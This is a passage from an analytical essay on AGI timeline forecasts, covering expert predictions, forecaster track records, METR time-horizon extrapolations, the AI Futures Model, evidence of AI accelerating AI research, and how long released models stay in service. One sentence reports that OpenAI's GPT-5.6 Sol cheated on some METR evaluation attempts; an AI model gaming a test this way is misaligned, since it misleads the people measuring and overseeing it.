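| January 2026, at Davos | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| About June 2026, at Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |

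Tom's Guide describes Hassabis's estimates as increasingly aggressive, which is correct for 2026, but its sequence starts only in December 2025. If 80,000 Hours is right about early 2025, he first lengthened his estimate and then shortened it, and his October date is close to where he started. His standard for AGI may also have changed. At Davos he wanted AGI to match the greatest scientists and artists and to have "physical intelligence", the control that athletes have over their bodies. Tom's Guide doesn't mention that physical requirement in its account of the October estimate. If he dropped it, his date could have moved earlier even if his other expectations stayed the same.

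Legg's forecast, by contrast, has stayed the same. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) quotes him in March 2024 standing by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. His view may still have changed. Suppose he had spread that 50% evenly over the five years from 2024 to 2028. If AGI hadn't arrived halfway through, 25 of the original 100 percentage points would be gone and 25 of the remaining 75 would fall before the deadline, so his forecast should have dropped to a third. To keep saying 50%, he must have seen progress that he counts as good evidence, or have expected most of the chance to fall late in the period all along.

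The two founders also agreed more than their headline dates suggested. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His full AGI includes feats such as new scientific theories, so it is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. Three to six years after 2028 is 2031 to 2034, well inside the range Hassabis gave at Davos a month later. Any real disagreement between them dates from 2026.

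### The sceptics' case

Marcus shares Hassabis's definition and thinks Hassabis was right in January and wrong in June. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) gives his main argument. AI companies bet on scaling, the pattern in which more data and computing power produce better models. Marcus says they treat this pattern as a law of nature when it is only an observed regularity, and that it has already begun to fade. He also says he has been hearing for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year.

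Marcus is right that no law guarantees the trend, but the claim that it is fading is harder to defend. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but he finds that even the most pessimistic one had AI advancing as fast as ever in late 2025. Marcus could make a different and better argument, that benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

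Many AI researchers share his doubts about scaling. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Voss (2026) reports this figure in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, whose dates are not always reliable. Its headline presents a forecast as new, but Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made it in January 2026 and had abandoned it by November.

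The AAAI question wasn't about dates, though people often cite the result as evidence for long timelines. A researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect somebody to find the missing piece soon. In the Cybernews poll, 66% either said that AGI already existed or expected it within five years, according to Playtech.ro, while 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views, assuming everybody answered both questions. Any who said that AGI already exists and also needs a breakthrough presumably either think the breakthrough has happened or misread the questions.

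People also quote Andrej Karpathy's ten-year estimate without its context. In October 2025 he called AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) "slop" and said it would take about ten years to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He had changed his mind about programming, but that doesn't mean he also gave up the ten-year estimate for agents in general, let alone for AGI.

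Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. They argue that benchmarks favor tasks that software can grade, which excludes most intellectual work. Books and websites supplied enough text to train language models, but no comparable record exists of people carrying out long tasks on a computer. If language models can't lead to AGI, someone would have to turn a new idea into working AGI in seven years.

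The argument about benchmarks is strong, and evidence from real workplaces partly supports it. The argument about training data looked weak almost immediately, because developers can let models practise on checkable tasks instead of collecting human examples, and coding agents improved sharply within months. Language models went from an obscure line of research in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams seven years later, which weakens the argument that a new idea would need more than seven years. That precedent makes a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 look overconfident, though it doesn't make AGI by then likely. To give a forecast that low, a forecaster would need to be almost certain both that current methods will fail and that nothing else will work in time.

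### How accurate earlier forecasts were

No one can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes, but forecasters have made many shorter-range predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scores 18 months of them. Todd has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025, so some of the forecasts are his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
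|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
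| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

(A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes at a given success rate. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue times twelve.)

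Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two measures, so the typical panelist missed by more than he did. The time-horizon forecasts went out of date especially fast. In the spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the record was 1.5 hours and asked them to forecast it for the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

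The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which Todd says could take years, but he counts hundreds of other important open problems as solved by October.

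Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. But he chose which forecasts to include, his own among them, and his article has a thesis to defend. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by early September, only one was correct, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. But five predictions is a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones.

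Amodei's failed prediction fits both accounts. By July 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. He was wrong about the date, and even his own company had not reached the share he predicted. But someone who took his prediction literally would have been closer to the truth than someone who ignored it.

AI researchers have also been too cautious over a longer period. 80,000 Hours notes that respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

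Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a larger test, covering 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. They were 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is therefore too strong for the 2025 benchmarks, although it holds for revenue.

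Epoch AI also compared the people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Track records are therefore hard to use for choosing between AGI dates, because a forecaster can be excellent at predicting next year's test scores without having any special insight into how high the scores must go before a system is AGI.

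In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published its best-known work, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies fully automate their coding and then reach superintelligence, all within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compare each numerical prediction for 2025 with what happened and express the result as a pace, where 100% means exactly on schedule. They estimate an overall pace of about 65%, and a later note raises this to about 75% using data up to July 2026.

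Accuracy varied a lot between predictions. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against the scenario's 85%. Time horizons progressed either at the predicted pace or at 66% of it, depending on whether one uses the scenario's model as intended or a published graph that contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures, although the higher ones would make their predictions look more accurate.

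The start of 2027 was about 21 months away when the scenario appeared. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress takes 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, so what was predicted for the start of 2027 would happen at the end of that year. What was predicted for the end of 2027, then 33 months away, would happen in mid-2029. At 75% of the pace, the two dates become about August 2027 and the end of 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, which the authors don't expect, because AI may speed up research while growth in computing power slows down. They had also never treated 2027 as their median. According to 80,000 Hours, they expected superhuman coders about a year and a half later than in the scenario, so they should have expected progress at roughly 65–75% of its pace.

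Forecasts of AI's economic effects have held up well so far. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. He had agreed with them, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

### Why forecasters still disagree when their definitions match

Forecasters' dates differ less when they mean the same thing by AGI, as with Hassabis and Legg, but they still differ considerably. Two surveys taken within a few months of each other, around the turn of 2025, asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The combined answers to AI Impacts' survey gave a 50% chance of it by 2042. In the survey Epoch AI analyzed, half of the respondents expected it by 2030.

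The obvious explanation for the twelve-year gap is that the two surveys reached different people. AI Impacts' respondents were published researchers, while AI Digest's mostly came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that follows AI progress. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to subscribe to a newsletter about it. The AI Digest respondents were mainly early in their careers, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Profession seems to matter less, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy.

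Selection explains why the newsletter readers and the conference researchers differ, but it doesn't show which group is right, or that only the readers were biased. The newsletter readers predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, while LEAP's panelists, whom the institute chose for their expertise or forecasting records, expected a score lower than that at the end of 2026.

The effect of incentives on forecasts is harder to measure. Company leaders need investors to pay for data centers, and an early date for AGI helps to justify the cost. Greg Brockman told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an agent that could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public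 take the technology more seriously. That motive isn't commercial, but it could still bias his forecasts. People who warn about AI aren't entirely independent of the companies or of each other either. According to Mother Jones, someone who co-wrote METR's report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. None of this shows that a forecast is wrong. If Todd's scoring is even roughly right, readers who heavily discounted the leaders' dates because of their motives would have made their own estimates less accurate.

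Forecasters disagree most deeply about whether benchmarks or economic effects are the better guide to when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their dispute is about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards machines that can do everything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

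The newest evidence is in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff actually give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being tidier than real work, because they need a clear pass or fail. His evidence is better suited to judging these forecasts than another test score would be, but it covers only a few months. It also includes little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the largest acceleration, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

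Some economic data favor the optimists, however. Customers are paying far more for AI than even optimistic forecasters expected, and they would be unlikely to pay that much for systems that only perform well on tests. But AI revenue can grow enormously before it shows up in GDP, so pessimists can still cite GDP as evidence for their view.

Finally, forecasters expect different obstacles. Someone who thinks AGI requires continual learning has to add the time needed to invent it. Others point out that coding agents became useful without it and see no reason other office work should differ. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

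Supplies of chips, electricity and money could also run short. 80,000 Hours calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period, because AI companies have so far grown by taking chips, power and skilled staff from other uses. At current growth rates, AI will use a huge share of all three by 2032, and training a single new model might cost a trillion dollars or more. After that, progress would depend on how fast the world can build chip factories. A forecaster who accepts this should place much of the probability of AGI before about 2032, when today's models might conceivably still be running somewhere, and spread the rest over a long period of slower progress, when they almost certainly would not be.

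## How an AGI date is calculated from trends

Many forecasts of early AGI rest partly on a short calculation. A forecaster takes a measure of what AI can do, works out how fast it is growing, chooses a level that would be enough for AGI, and extends the trend until it reaches that level. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

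### From timed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

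The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human attempts at them.

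Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers reduced every result to success or failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the formula gives 50%), and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model that could do half of all two-hour tasks had an 80% horizon of only 20 to 30 minutes.

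*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether this gap arises because a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If so, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, which makes the success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

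The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The doubling time depends on which years and tasks are used to calculate it. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models were the same, but on the new tasks two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. Most later estimates are around four months.

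### The formula and a worked example

With a starting horizon, a doubling time and a threshold, the date follows:

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the current horizon and the threshold. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or about 5.75 doublings. At four months per doubling, reaching that threshold takes 23 months, which gives a date of April 2028.

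| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The calculated date is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the starting measurement. If METR had overestimated the current horizon by a factor of ten, reaching the threshold would take 3.3 more doublings, which adds 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. An error in the doubling time affects every doubling, so it matters more the further away the threshold is.

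*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at a 50% success rate, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. If it kept doubling at that rate from 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026, it would reach a working month in April 2027 and a working year in May 2028. Kwa and colleagues' 2025 extrapolation had put the working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

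### What the date refers to

In this example, April 2028 is when AI would complete 80% of the month-long tasks in a collection like METR's, not when AGI would arrive. To get an AGI date, a forecaster has to claim that a particular horizon amounts to AGI, which can't be established by measurement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is unclear which horizon would correspond even to its narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

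*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates METR's data to the same thresholds, points out that the horizon measures how long the work would take a human expert. A model might therefore finish a month-long task in an afternoon rather than run unattended for a month. The paper presents its dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as predictions of when AI will replace software products.

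A model's time horizon also depends on which human experts are timed. Kwa and colleagues tested models on a few real jobs from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. If the same ratio held for longer jobs, a month's work for a newcomer would take an experienced employee one to four days. METR times people who know the field but not the particular project, so its horizons are closer to a newcomer's times than to an experienced employee's.

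### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model is a more elaborate version of the same calculation. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many chips, effective compute doubles. The inputs include forecasts of computing power, human research labor, and how much AI contributes to research. The model also uses an estimate of how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. Until August 2026, this estimate came from METR's time horizons. The model's outputs are probability distributions for when the Automated Coder and more powerful systems will arrive.

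AI's contribution to research creates a feedback loop. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner, so each doubling can take less time than the one before. If every doubling takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the previous one, and the first takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$D \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

months. In the worked example, a working year was 9.3 doublings away and would take 37 months at a constant pace. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 25 months, and the date would move from June 2029 to June 2028. With the same 10%, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months, so every threshold, however high, would fall before the autumn of 2029. This is a toy version of what the AI Futures Model does, but it shows why people who agree on all the data so far can disagree so much about the future. A 10% change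 per doubling is hard to detect in noisy measurements.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed the changes partly to METR's revised tasks, which showed a faster trend, and to new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had stayed on that trend. Both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgment he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, lowering that threshold alone moves the date about six months earlier.

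The August update added two other ways to find the threshold. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the AI Futures Project prefers, is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is the uplift minus 1:

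$$\text{date} = \text{start} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{uplift needed} - 1}{\text{current uplift} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 once there is an Automated Coder. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and lead to May 2028. The table shows how the date changes when one of his estimates changes.

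| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median figure | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |

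The current uplift is surprisingly uncertain for something happening now. The figure of 4 comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity, which the AI Futures Project thinks are probably too high. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the range of 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study. METR believed this range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

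The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose all the parameters after years of thinking about when the milestone would arrive, and all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought this forecast was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

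The overall dates in the August update were only slightly earlier than in April. The update also made explicit that these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be later if governments or companies slowed it down. METR's report on Anthropic then prompted the much larger change of November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the project's forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of the kind of acceleration METR reported at only about 4%.

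### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The calculated date depends heavily on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, which don't measure how much faster the work went. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. That would require each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

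Anthropic's own threshold is also based on speed: the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez writes that Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached this point, and invited METR to check. METR plotted the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three internal ones that were better than anything the public had seen. Around October 2025, the scores began rising about twice as fast. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

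METR's best guess of a twofold acceleration contradicts Anthropic's August position, but its range is 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could still have been right. The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the internal models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raises the estimate to about 1.9.

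Halving the doubling time in the worked example would count some of the acceleration twice, because the four-month figure is partly based on models released after October 2025. It would also bring the working-month date forward from April 2028 to April 2027. METR's newest doubling time is 3.6 months, only slightly shorter than four. If AI research at Anthropic really is going twice as fast, the effect on publicly available models has so far been modest.

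A cheaper test gives less dramatic results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human makes more research progress per dollar than an AI. METR tried it on a community project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500. Six AI models had up to $10,000 each. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These models are already out of date, and volunteers had already heavily optimized the version they started from, so few easy gains were left. But most AI research at a large company has a budget well above $3,300.

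### Where the extrapolation could go wrong

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, because without failures the upper end of the curve is poorly constrained. By early 2026, there were few tasks left that the best models failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. She works at METR and still took the result as a sign that her January forecast was too low.

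METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270. At four months per doubling, that range shifts any date calculated from the results by 18 months.

The November update deals with part of this problem by adding much longer tasks. But timing a professional for a week or a month is expensive, so the longer the tasks get, the more METR has to rely on estimates of how long people would need. A forecaster can also avoid the uncertain measurements, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does by leaving out every model with a time horizon above 16 hours, but this ignores the newest evidence.

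A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Software can score every task, almost none of the tasks penalize mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other agents. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

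Kwa and colleagues anticipated some of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. If that holds more widely, messiness delays the date without changing the slope of the line. But software could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the comparison couldn't cover work that depends on judgment.

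METR's new tasks do include such work, and the results support Witkin's view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next takes the same kind of judgment, so a model could have a very long horizon on coding tasks and still need people to direct it.

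Data from real work at OpenAI can be used to check the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures, with the two groups treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the fitted 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% estimates are uncertain because they are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, though they agree with the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon.

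The same data can therefore support a fast trend or a nearly flat one, depending on how much reliability a forecaster demands. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, describes the whole success curve as a more complete summary than the 50% horizon. An employer who has to check every result may get little from an agent that succeeds half the time on longer tasks.

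The level is also very different, since a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about one-eighteenth of a working week. Some of that gap may come from whose working time is measured. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code well, a task that takes them two hours could take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours by METR's ratio. A constant 18-fold gap would delay every date by about 17 months at four months per doubling. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, a fixed correction won't be enough, and the error in dates taken from METR's line will grow the further ahead they are.

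Growth could also slow because chips, power or money run short. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January revision, calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent gain to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training behind reasoning models. Companies could increase this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but this doesn't refute the prediction, which runs to the end of 2027.

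A later slowdown would affect distant thresholds much more than near ones. If horizons double every four months until May 2028 and every eight months after that, the working-month date of April 2028 doesn't change, but the working year arrives in mid-2030 instead of mid-2029. The AI Futures Model can include such a slowdown because computing power is one of its inputs. But those inputs were out of date in August 2026, and Halstead thought they understated how much companies would spend.

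### A line through successive models

Every point on METR's chart is a different model. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and because its weights are fixed, it will never be able to do longer tasks, however long someone keeps it running. The line goes up only because developers keep releasing better models. Kwa and colleagues drew it from 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, about one every six months. At that pace, developers would release around six more after Claude Mythos Preview by mid-2029, when the trend would reach a horizon of one working year, and they now release models faster than that.

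By the time Kwa and colleagues set out to measure the time horizons of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions from public use. The researchers tested the closest models still available and plotted the results at the originals' release dates, near the start of the trend line.

Anyone who takes an AGI date from this method therefore assumes that a series of new models will overtake today's. The calculation doesn't require any of them to learn after release, because every model on the trend line so far has had fixed weights while METR tested it. It also doesn't require anyone to stop using the old ones. A provider can keep serving a model for years after a better one appears, if enough customers still want it and the chips it runs on aren't worth more for something else.

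## How long a released model stays in service

Anthropic and OpenAI now stop serving most of their language models within about a year and a half of release. This counts against the same-model reading, at least if "lasting" means that providers still serve today's models or many people still rely on them, which is the fairer test. An ordinary commercial model will last until AGI only if AGI arrives that soon after its release or somebody has a reason to keep it running longer.

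### From release to shutdown

Other companies' software reaches these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI classes a model on its API as active until it deprecates it. Anthropic also has active and deprecated stages, with a "legacy" stage between them for models that no longer get updates and that it might deprecate later.

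Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice, but every notice from December 2025 to September 2026 was between 60 and 62 days. OpenAI's minimum is six months, but specialised variants, such as those for coding, get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks.

If an insurer's software sends every claim to GPT-5 for a summary, it will get error messages after the model is shut down on 11 December 2026 until somebody changes the model's name in the code. That takes a minute, but checking that the new model's summaries are as good takes much longer. Customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-5 will stop working at the same time. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, so from 6 January 2027 these customers can't use it to repeat the training on a newer model.

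People who use ChatGPT rather than the API may hardly notice a retirement. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The app also drops models much sooner than the API does. GPT-5.1 lasted four months in ChatGPT and GPT-5 lasted six, but both are due to stay on the API for at least 16 months. GPT-4.5 was an exception, because OpenAI removed it from the API in July 2025 but let paying ChatGPT users keep it until June 2026.

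### Service lives so far

The end dates below are for each developer's own API. Most come from the companies' schedules, including OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The release dates come mainly from endoflife.date, including its *OpenAI API models* page. The site tracks when software loses support and accepts corrections from readers.

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
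| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (scheduled) | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
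| Claude Haiku 3 | 13 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 14 months |
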